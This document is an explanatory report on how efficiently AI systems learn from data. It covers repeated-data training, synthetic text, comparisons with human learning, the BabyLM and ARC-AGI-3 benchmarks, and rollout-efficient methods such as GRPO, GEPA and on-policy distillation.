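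The team also tried the method on an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, which they trained further on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average across three mathematics tests, while one model trained on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Part of the gain came from better settings. Changing the batch size alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model trained on 73 billion did not have that change. The comparison also leaves out the text Meta had already used to train the original model.

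### The Slowrun contest

Q Labs (2026), an AI research group, runs a contest called NanoGPT Slowrun to test how well such methods can work. Everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. Entrants in the unlimited track can use up to 64 Nvidia H100 chips for a week. Other contests of this kind reward speed, which rules out methods that learn more from the text but take longer.

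*q0* (2026), a paper on training with many passes, gives the losses of ordinary models trained on different amounts of text. Interpolating between them turns each contest result into a data saving:

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Data saving | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 26 | One model with 2.7 billion parameters | 3.402 | 3.9 times | 6 |
| February 27 | Eight such models, averaged | 3.264 | 5.2 times | 54 |
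| March 7 | Each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 8.0 times | 130 |
| March 19 | Larger models that run some layers repeatedly | 3.045 | 10 times | 700 |
| April 23 | More models and several changes to the training method | 3.001 | 12 times | 2,200 |

The March 19 entry was an ensemble totaling 18 billion parameters, or 180 for every token of text, according to Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). The April entry was the best in the unlimited track as of early May. It used about 350 times as much computing time as the first entry and roughly tripled the data saving. The first entry cost about $12, so the April entry would cost about $4,200 at the same rate.

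The savings look large partly because ordinary models gain little from extra text at this level. Going from 1 billion to 1.4 billion tokens lowers their loss by only 0.08, so a small improvement in loss counts as a large saving of text. The baseline is also easier to beat than Kim and colleagues' because it takes the best of three standard model sizes at each amount of text, without tuning size and repetition together. Commercial models also train on far more than 100 million tokens, and Q Labs considers it an open question whether the winning methods work at larger scales.

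Even so, the contest shows that changes in method matter as well as size. On the track limited to one hour on eight chips, entrants lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months. By the same conversion, that raised the data saving from 3.9 times to about 6 times, using only a quarter more computing time than the first entry. By April, the record-holding model on this track was smaller than the one the track started with.

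### Larger models and more passes

In November, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) published *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, which presents a formula that includes both overfitting and the gain from ensembles. They also worked out how to raise weight decay as models grow and make more passes over the text. With these adjustments, loss kept falling as they added compute on the same text. They recommend more passes for larger models, whereas Lovelace and colleagues, who kept weight decay fixed when they fitted their formula, recommend fewer.

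Some of their ensembles need no extra training compute, because the team saves copies of one model at different points in a single training run and averages the copies' predictions. Running several copies still takes more compute each time someone uses the system.

The fitted settings stayed close to the best ones at 16 times the compute used to fit them. The quadrillion parameters in the paper's title come from a much longer extrapolation, to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, where the formula gives more than 300 parameters per token, about 7,000 times the Chinchilla ratio. The Chinchilla ratio would pair 5 trillion tokens with a 250-billion-parameter model. Training that model for a single pass takes 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the extrapolated run would take about 13,000 times as many. Some of the fitted settings come from runs on only 50 million tokens, so the forecast is highly uncertain.

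Repeating data may be more useful where new data is hard to produce. Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, applied one repeated-data recipe to molecules, DNA and crystal structures. Their models matched standard ones trained on up to 56 times more distinct data for molecules, and 24 times more for DNA and crystals. Public databases hold just over two million crystal structures, and simulating one can take hours on a supercomputer, so training on the existing structures again can take less compute than producing more.

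### Synthetic text

Another way to use compute is to have a model write new training text. Kim and colleagues trained an ensemble of eight models with 300 million parameters each, had it generate text without a prompt, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size, and needed only an eighth of the ensemble's compute to run. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another.

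More surprisingly, the method also worked with a single model as the teacher. The new model was the same size as its teacher but did better, matching the estimated limit for an infinitely large single model. The teacher had learned only from the same 200 million tokens, so its text could hardly contain new facts about the world. One theoretical explanation is that a new model, starting from different random weights, combines what it would have learned on its own with what the teacher learned, much as an ensemble does. Earlier studies had found that models can deteriorate when they train on generated text, but Kim and colleagues avoided this by keeping the original text in the training data.

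Each synthetic token takes more compute than a natural one. Training on a natural token takes about 6N operations. The total rises to 8N if a model of the same size has to generate the token first, and to 22N if an ensemble of eight such models does. These totals exclude the compute used to train the teachers.

Some ways to vary or extend a dataset take fewer resources. Chai and Xiong tried splitting the same words into different tokens on each pass. This helped only when they repeated the text many times, and it increased the number of tokens the model had to process. Muennighoff and colleagues added real data of another kind, Python code. In their experiments, this doubled the effective number of tokens, even for tests of ordinary language.

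Generated data can add more when something outside the model checks it. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way to make synthetic data, where the successful rollouts are the new samples. The check supplies information the model didn't have, but only if some rollouts succeed.

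## How much less efficiently than people do AI systems learn, and does it matter?

A teenager speaks fluently after encountering a tiny fraction of the language that a model processes in training, which shows that far more sample-efficient learning is possible. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour encounters roughly 200 million by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a million-fold difference.

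### Checking the numbers

Eighteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words at Patel's rate. That is a reasonable middle estimate. *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a paper on teaching small models to tell stories, extrapolates from a study of children's language to estimate 100 million to 1 billion words by age 13. Patel's rate gives about 150 million by that age.

The million-fold ratio is at the high end. The largest *K2-Horizon* model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, which is about 75,000 times Patel's human total. A million times that total would be 200 trillion. The gap narrows slightly because a word averages slightly more than one token. People therefore need tens of thousands of times less language than the models whose makers publish the amount of training text.

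Patel's other main example is driving, which a teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. The ratio depends heavily on what one counts. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, which at 30 miles an hour is 6.7 million hours, or about 70 times as much. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system, which at the same speed is about 3,600 times as much. These totals don't measure how much data the companies needed, because the cars had already learned to drive before covering many of those miles, and not every mile becomes training data.

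### Evolution, the senses and the size of the brain

Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn may resemble a pretrained model more than a blank one. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. It has about 3 billion letters, which Patel counts as 3 gigabytes, but each letter is one of four and needs only two bits, so the genome fits in 0.75 gigabytes. Only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins. A leading model's weights take up terabytes. Patel thinks that evolution instead found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which measure the error that learning tries to reduce, and that the brain still learns its connections within a lifetime.

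This rules out an inherited store of facts, but a small genome can still give a learner a big advantage. A few megabytes could specify what to pay attention to, what to find rewarding and how to explore. Evolution took an enormous number of lifetimes to find those few megabytes, and AI developers may need a lot of compute to find an equivalent.

Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each further skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. His point holds for skills a model acquires through training, but a pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. In this process, called in-context learning, the model adapts to the text it is given while its weights stay fixed, and it normally loses what it learned when that text is gone.

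Children also see, hear and touch things, which a word count leaves out. Patel estimates that the senses would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. By that estimate, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens has had between tens and 1,500 times as much data as a person. The ratio depends on how finely one divides what a person sees into tokens. At about 40,000 tokens per waking second, a person would reach 15 trillion by the age of 18.

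Patel replies that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent without much of this data. Most sensory data is visual, so people born blind are strong evidence that the volume of sensory data isn't what makes people learn quickly. But blind people still touch things, move around and act on the world, so they don't show that experience outside language is unimportant. Patel also claims that deaf people take in far fewer than 200 million words, which is doubtful for those who grow up with sign language, because signed conversation is language too.

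The brain is also larger than any current model. Patel compares its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, with perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, but under the Chinchilla formula even an infinitely large one would still need roughly a tenth as much, which would only reduce a ratio of 75,000 to 7,500.

That calculation holds pretraining loss constant, though, and people are poor at predicting the next token of arbitrary web text. The comparison between people and models is about abilities such as conversation or programming. A modest fall in loss might greatly improve a model's ability to learn new tasks, so the formula doesn't show how much a brain-sized model would gain in those abilities.

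### Starting knowledge and extra compute

Much of the remaining gap may arise because people bring prior knowledge to a task, while the AI systems they are compared with start from nothing. Dubey and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a simple platform game, which people normally finished in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised objects such as ladders and enemies so that players couldn't recognise them, players took more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random. Most changes of this kind had little effect on a reinforcement-learning agent playing a similar game, because it had no prior knowledge of the objects to begin with.

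Model size and compute also affect how much data a system needs. The computer in many Tesla cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has roughly 3,000 times as many synapses. A model small enough to fit in the car will probably need more data to learn to drive.

A system that uses more compute on each sample can come much closer to human sample efficiency. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, learns a model of the game, uses it to simulate the results of possible moves, and learns repeatedly from old recordings. The simulated moves use compute but don't count as samples. After about two hours of play on each of a set of Atari games, the system had a median score 1.29 times the human benchmark. It still did badly on some games that require long exploration before any reward.

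These explanations narrow the gap but don't close it. Nobody has a general learning algorithm that could spend 16 years on varied experience and then learn to drive in 20 hours. Someone might discover one that needs little data and little compute, but the known ways to approach human sample efficiency mostly use more compute per sample. Human learning is therefore weak evidence that self-improving AI can run on modest hardware.

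### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, has entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers provide a collection that includes speech to children, film subtitles and children's stories, but entrants may assemble their own.

At first there was no limit on how often a model could go over its text. In the 2024 contest, models that made more passes did better, which favoured teams with more compute. Children also don't hear everything said to them repeated dozens of times. From 2025 the organisers therefore limited the number of words a model could read, counting repeats, to 1 billion, or 100 million in the smaller track. They don't limit compute directly because, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for papers for this year's contest,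 requiring teams to calculate it might have discouraged some from entering.

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that new architectures and training objectives worked best. The most popular approach, presenting the text in a planned order such as easy to hard, was less effective. Once there was a limit on how much text a model could see during training, compute and performance were no longer consistently related. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find better methods without large clusters.

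Models can learn a good deal of grammar from these small datasets. One standard test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ slightly and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the contest's multilingual track was 80.75% in early May, and that its own French-only model scored 85.97% on a similar test in Quebec French.

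The models are much worse at learning from examples in a prompt. The organisers wanted to use prompts in place of some tests that require further training, but found that models trained on so little data couldn't reliably learn in context. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the internal circuits for this ability appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Children learn new words and games from a few examples after hearing far less language.

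Adding pictures hasn't helped much so far. In 2024 no entry in the track that combined text with images beat the organisers' own baselines, and such models were still hard to train in 2025. We can't tell from the contest whether a brain-sized network would do better. The organisers' main text-only baseline has about 120 million parameters, and the brain has nearly a million times as many synapses.

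### Learning an unfamiliar game

BabyLM measures how much a model learns from scratch, while the ARC-AGI tests measure how quickly a finished system learns something new. François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI tests in 2019 and defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system turns its experience and existing knowledge into skill at new tasks. High skill alone isn't enough to show intelligence, because a developer can get it by supplying a lot of practice or building in the answer. ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes the same idea as a conversion ratio between information from an environment and an agent's behaviour.

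In the original test, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its newest test, explains how extra training can undermine the test: a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions and train on them. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model had evidently seen ARC data in training, because its reasoning used the correct code numbers for the colours although the prompt hadn't given them.

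Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that took the test without that head start. It was trained from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card, and scored 44% on the original test's public puzzles and 7% on the harder second version. Large pretrained models now score up to 98.5% on the original, but after training on far more data of other kinds.

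ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few possible actions, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. A sample here is one action in the game. For each level that a system completes, its score, before a cap for beating the human baseline, is

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human number is roughly the median among testers who finished the level. If that number is 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If it needed 100, it would score 1%, though ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human median. Later levels count for more. Reasoning and calls to software tools don't count as actions, so the score measures experience with the game and doesn't account for compute.

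When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest reasoning setting, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. Once leading models worked out a game's rules, they generally played about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games.

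The scaffold around the model had a large effect on scores. ARC Prize's standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Another scaffold preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table combines the best scores in ARC Prize's *Results* with standard-scaffold scores from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Best listed score |
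|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two kinds of memory had already tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. A system that forgets what it has tried must take more actions to relearn it, so some of the apparent slowness in learning is due to poor memory.

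High action efficiency was also expensive. The GPT-6 Astra run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. The cost of a good score may fall quickly, however. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran an openly available model for nine hours on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard. It learned each game by recording confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, without changing its weights during play. But its developers started from a model with 176 billion parameters that another company had pretrained, and improved it with reinforcement learning.

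These results are strong evidence that AI systems can learn some unfamiliar tasks from no more experience than people need, but they don't show that training itself has become equally efficient. People also arrive with years of experience, so leaving out pretraining is fair for measuring how fast a finished system adapts, though not for measuring how much data it took to build. The human baseline is also less demanding than it may sound, because it leaves out people who failed to finish a level, and a game could qualify for the test if two of its ten testers completed it. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

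### Does the gap matter?

Patel argues that inefficient training can still make economic sense because a model needs training only once and can then serve billions of sessions. Nobody would pay to train a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer, because that person could work on only one project at a time.

Suppose the data and training for a new skill cost $10 million. That adds one cent to the cost of each use if the skill is used a billion times, but $10,000 if it is used only 1,000 times. Low sample efficiency therefore matters much less for common tasks than for rare ones.

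Patel says laboratories pay for common skills by hiring experts to write examples and marking guides for particular kinds of work, such as converting old documents into polished Word files or drafting securities filings. Each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and the companies that supply this data earn billions of dollars a year. Patel says reinforcement learning then adds hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task, though the K2 Team used at most 128.

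Patel believes that most recent progress has come from such data rather than from better learning. Patel's evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but they can't copy unpublished training methods that way. However, the copied model may have improved because of better methods, so the speed of copying doesn't show what produced the original gain.

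Spreading the cost works only if the data exists or someone can produce it. Robotics is a harder case than office work. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but according to Patel, even millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't enabled robots to do complex, open-ended tasks.

It also works less well when the task keeps changing. Some jobs, which Patel thinks include software engineering, regularly bring problems unlike anything in the training data. Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Tests on real work give this argument some support. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Both models in the title score very highly on ARC-AGI-3, so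 learning a short game quickly evidently doesn't guarantee good work in an unfamiliar office. The models may have failed because they learn slowly, but they may also have lacked information that employees have, or made mistakes on tasks they know well.

A model doesn't have to master every unfamiliar job if it can help build a better learner. Patel describes the laboratories' plan as automating AI research first, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Although researchers regularly face new problems, an inefficient learner can still discover an efficient method if it can run enough experiments and recognise a good result. Evolution, for example, produced human brains through a very wasteful search. Training methods for small datasets are also unusually easy to test, because a computer can train a model on a fixed amount of text and measure its loss without human help.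 The plan is more doubtful if the decisive ideas can only be shown to work in very large training runs, which take too much compute to repeat often.

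## How can a system learn more from each attempt?

Laboratories use reinforcement learning to teach models skills that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that learning a new task usually takes tens of thousands of rollouts, or attempts, and cites projects that used hundreds of thousands. One reason so many are needed is that a long attempt often yields only a pass or a fail.

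### How much can a pass or fail teach?

The information in a result depends on how surprising it is. If a model succeeds at a fraction p of its attempts, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

At a success rate of 50%, each term is 0.5 and the total is 1 bit, the most that such a score can carry. At 1%, a success gives 6.6 bits but happens only once in 100 attempts, so it adds 0.066 bits to the average. The 99 failures each give almost no information and together add 0.014 bits. The total is 0.08 bits, so it takes about 12 rollouts to get as much information as one rollout gives at 50%.

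In *bits per sample*, Patel compares this with pretraining, where the model sees the right answer whatever it guessed. That is worth −log₂ p bits. For an answer one token long, the comparison looks like this:

| Success rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.01 |

Patel adds that if every tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of compute, a model learning from scratch spends most of its training in the lower rows. This explains why developers arrange reinforcement-learning tasks from easy to hard. It also explains why programs that play against themselves learn well, since an opponent of equal strength keeps the success rate near 50%.

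### Comparing rollouts in a group

The K2 Team compared each rollout with the others in its group using a formula from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The formula produces a value called the rollout's advantage, which is the same for every token in the rollout. Training uses the advantage to adjust the probabilities of those tokens, within limits on how much one update can change the model. The updated model then generates new rollouts for the next step.

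If the model succeeds 1% of the time and generates a group of 12 rollouts per task, about 89% of the groups will contain no successes, and the model will learn nothing from them. In a group with one success, the success gets an advantage of 3.3 and each failure gets −0.3.

Even then, the signal is crude. If a rollout begins well but fails because of one slip near the end, training discourages the good beginning as much as the slip. Correcting this requires many other rollouts, including some with the same beginning and a better ending.

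GRPO also uses extra attempts to save memory. Earlier methods trained a second model to predict how well an attempt would score, then compared the actual score with that prediction. DeepSeek replaced the prediction with the group's average score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO therefore tends to need far more attempts per task than methods with a second model. The memory saving was worthwhile for DeepSeek, which used GRPO to raise a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

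### Is reinforcement learning really so inefficient?

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes the best-known case that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to train frontier models. Ord estimates that a token of pretraining text gives a model at most 16 bits of information at the start and about 3 bits for most of training. A reasoning rollout of 10,000 tokens with a pass-or-fail score gives at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. A long software task that takes a million tokens gives a hundredth as much per token. Ord concludes that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

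This argument is about compute, because a rollout that is a hundred times longer provides the same amount of information but requires the model to generate a hundred times as many tokens.

Ord calls these figures ceilings. A model may not absorb everything that pretraining offers, and a task with partial credit can give more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly matters.

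The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) builds its reply on that last point. Reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten training steps, which would be impossible if only the number of bits mattered. The essay's best evidence is a comparison with supervised training on the model's own successful rollouts. That method gives the model something to learn from at every token, so by Ord's measure it should do much better than reinforcement learning, but it usually does worse. The essay's explanation is that most tokens in a successful rollout have little to do with why it succeeded, and learning to predict them drowns out the useful signal.

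The essay reports no measurements of its own, but the comparison is a good reason not to rank methods by bits alone. The essay also agrees with much of Ord and Patel's argument. A few well-aimed bits are enough only if the model can nearly do the task already, and they could never teach it a language from scratch. Developers therefore often train a model on examples of the desired behaviour before starting reinforcement learning.

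Ord expects the main drawback of reinforcement learning to be narrower improvement. Pretraining improved models at thousands of unplanned skills, whereas reinforcement learning mostly improves the skills that developers select. In a companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on little data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

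### More computation per step in Atari games

Researchers worked on the same problem with video games before language models became the field's main focus. In the Atari 100k test, an agent gets 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, to learn each game. EfficientZero, the predecessor of EfficientZero V2, passed the median human score in 2021. It simulated dozens of possible continuations before each move. BBF, published in 2023, also reached human level, but without simulating moves. It used a larger network and updated it eight times per action, whereas DQN, the classic Atari agent of the 2010s, made one update every four actions.

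BBF therefore made 32 times as many updates per action as DQN. It still made fewer in total, because DQN played 500 times as long. Both EfficientZero and BBF learned each game from scratch, so skill at one game didn't help them with the next.

BBF could learn repeatedly from the same recorded play, but this works much less well for language models. According to the reply to Ord and Patel, even moderately outdated rollouts can make a language model's training stall or collapse, perhaps because pretraining has already finely tuned the weights. Researchers have therefore had to look for more information in each fresh rollout.

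### Reflection in words

A rollout leaves behind a full record of the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any error messages. GRPO reduces all of this to one number. GEPA, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, has a language model read the record and rewrite the prompt, while the weights stay fixed:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from a pool and runs it on three training tasks.
2. An evaluator scores the results and adds comments, such as which documents a search failed to find.
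3. A language model reads the records and comments, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three tasks. If the score improves, it tests the prompt on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

One of the tests, HotpotQA, consists of questions that require facts from several documents. The original instruction for the second search was a single line telling the model to produce a query. GEPA turned it into a page of advice. For example, if the question is about a whole region and the first document gives the population of a small parish, the model should search for the region next.

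GEPA picks the next prompt to rewrite from those that score highest on at least one validation task, even if their average is lower. On four tests, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for a version that always started from the current best prompt. The approach resembles open-ended search, which can keep lower-scoring solutions as stepping stones to better ones.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For each test, GRPO had 24,000 rollouts, from 500 steps with four tasks per step and 12 rollouts per task.

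| Test | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several documents) | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 3,593 |
| LiveBench (mathematics) | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 1,839 |
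| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 1,839 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tests with 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts. The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. That figure counts GEPA's rollouts only up to its best result but counts all of GRPO's, and GRPO never improved on the original prompt in that test.

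The run was also short by current standards, since 24,000 rollouts would fill only 12 to 23 of the K2 Team's batches. The comparison therefore shows which method learns faster from few rollouts, but not which performs better after many. GRPO's win on AIME suggests that a better prompt can't replace changing the weights when the model lacks the necessary skill. Skill at competition mathematics is harder to put into words than advice about where to search next.

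GEPA saves rollouts partly by using richer feedback, which someone has to build into the evaluator. It also uses model calls to read the records and write new prompts. *GEPA-Curator* (2026), which presents a later variant, estimates that these calls made up 7% of GEPA's cost on web-browsing tasks and just over half on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

Much of GEPA's machinery may be unnecessary. Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, gave one agent tools to inspect failures, edit the prompt and test it again. The agent scored about as well as GEPA on most of the same six tests, with 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer rollouts and for a total of $17.40 instead of $64.50. But each new prompt was a revision of the last, which made early mistakes hard to undo. On an insurance task, one of the agent's first revisions added an instruction to answer in plain text instead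 of using the submission tool. Every later prompt kept that instruction, and GEPA scored 10 points higher.

Dumitrescu and colleagues, who work for the automation company UiPath, also repeated each measurement five times. On AIME, which has only 30 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the original prompt ran from 42.0% to 52.7%, so a gain of a few points in one run could easily be due to chance. The gains on HotpotQA are much larger than that.

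GEPA's prompts remain useful when the model changes. Prompts developed on Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The prompts don't carry over to other kinds of task, because each gives advice about only one kind. The model also has to process the longer prompt with every request.

### A grade for every token

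Another way to get more from a rollout is to grade each token of it. In on-policy distillation, a small student model attempts a task and a stronger teacher model reads the attempt. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own rollouts, so it meets its own mistakes and not just the teacher's polished solutions. Each token gets the score

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

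Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher would have given it 3%. The score is ln(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave a token 30% and the teacher 60%, the score is about +0.7.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from an AI company in San Francisco, shows how a teacher model graded a student model's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and failed to account for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the words that started this line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the words before it. A pass-or-fail score would have penalised every word equally.

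On-policy distillation can save a lot of compute. Alibaba's Qwen team used 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning to raise an 8-billion-parameter model from 55.0% to 67.6% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. The method can still require many rollouts. When Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the result, its model went from 60% to 70% using about 77,000 problems with four rollouts each.

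A more controlled experiment shows that the savings come from reusing what the teacher has already learned. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute. Because the teacher had to be trained first, the two stages together took slightly more compute than reinforcement learning alone. The lab describes reinforcement learning as a search for good strategies and distillation as a shortcut to a strategy already found.

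The method can also work with fewer training problems. A student trained on 5,120 rollouts of a single calculus question came close to its teacher's score on AIME. By contrast, a model that practises one problem repeatedly under reinforcement learning often just memorises the answer.

Distillation needs a teacher, which limits its use for self-improvement. The student scores best by matching the teacher, so a system that is already the best of its kind has nobody to learn from. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) suggest that when checked examples are scarce, pass-or-fail scores are most useful for models that can discover better behaviour, and token-by-token grading is most useful for compressing what they discover into another model. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), which summarises later research, reports that token-by-token grading becomes surprisingly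 brittle on long tasks.

### Changing the weights during use

Distillation and GRPO normally take place before a model goes into service. Some researchers want models to keep updating their weights while they work.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT built SEAL (2025), in which a model writes its own training material. Given a new passage, the model lists its implications and trains on them, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers rewarded the material that led to the best answers, so the model learned to write material it could learn from.

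Training on the passage alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 32.7% to 33.5%. With SEAL, the model reached 47.0%, slightly more than with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, a small model chose how to train itself on ARC puzzles and solved 72.5% of them, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose. However, the test included only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked puzzles known to be solvable with the right training.

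SEAL learns more from each passage by using compute on trial runs. To score one set of notes, the system has to train and test a copy of the model, which took 30 to 45 seconds even for these small models. The model keeps what it learns in its weights, but its answers about earlier passages got worse as the researchers gave it new ones.

TTT-Discover (2026), from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, avoids that difficulty by training a model on a single problem. It runs reinforcement learning on an open model with about 120 billion parameters, for 50 steps of 512 rollouts each. The method favours the best attempts over a good average, because the user needs only one excellent solution. A run costs a few hundred dollars. The solution is the only lasting result, since the training isn't meant to teach the model anything useful for other problems.

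TTT-Discover uses a lot of compute, at 25,600 rollouts per problem. The question is whether changing the model's weights gets more out of those rollouts than sampling from a fixed model. One of its successes was on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which asks how small the greatest overlap between a function and its complement can be. TTT-Discover lowered the bound to 0.380876, from the 0.380923 that Google DeepMind's program-search system AlphaEvolve had found.

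*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) reached 0.380882, or 87% of TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve, without any training. Its method has a fixed model, about a sixth the size of TTT-Discover's, propose many changes to the best program so far, then keeps the best result and repeats. When the paper also tried updating the weights, the average quality of the programs rose but the best one got worse. It used a different training method from TTT-Discover's, so this doesn't settle whether weight updates help, but it shows that sampling from a fixed model is a strong and simple alternative that they have to beat.

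### Forgetting

A system that keeps learning has to hold on to what it already knows. Thinking Machines Lab measured how hard this is by training a model on the company's internal documents:

| Model | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% general chat | 36% | 79% |
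| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

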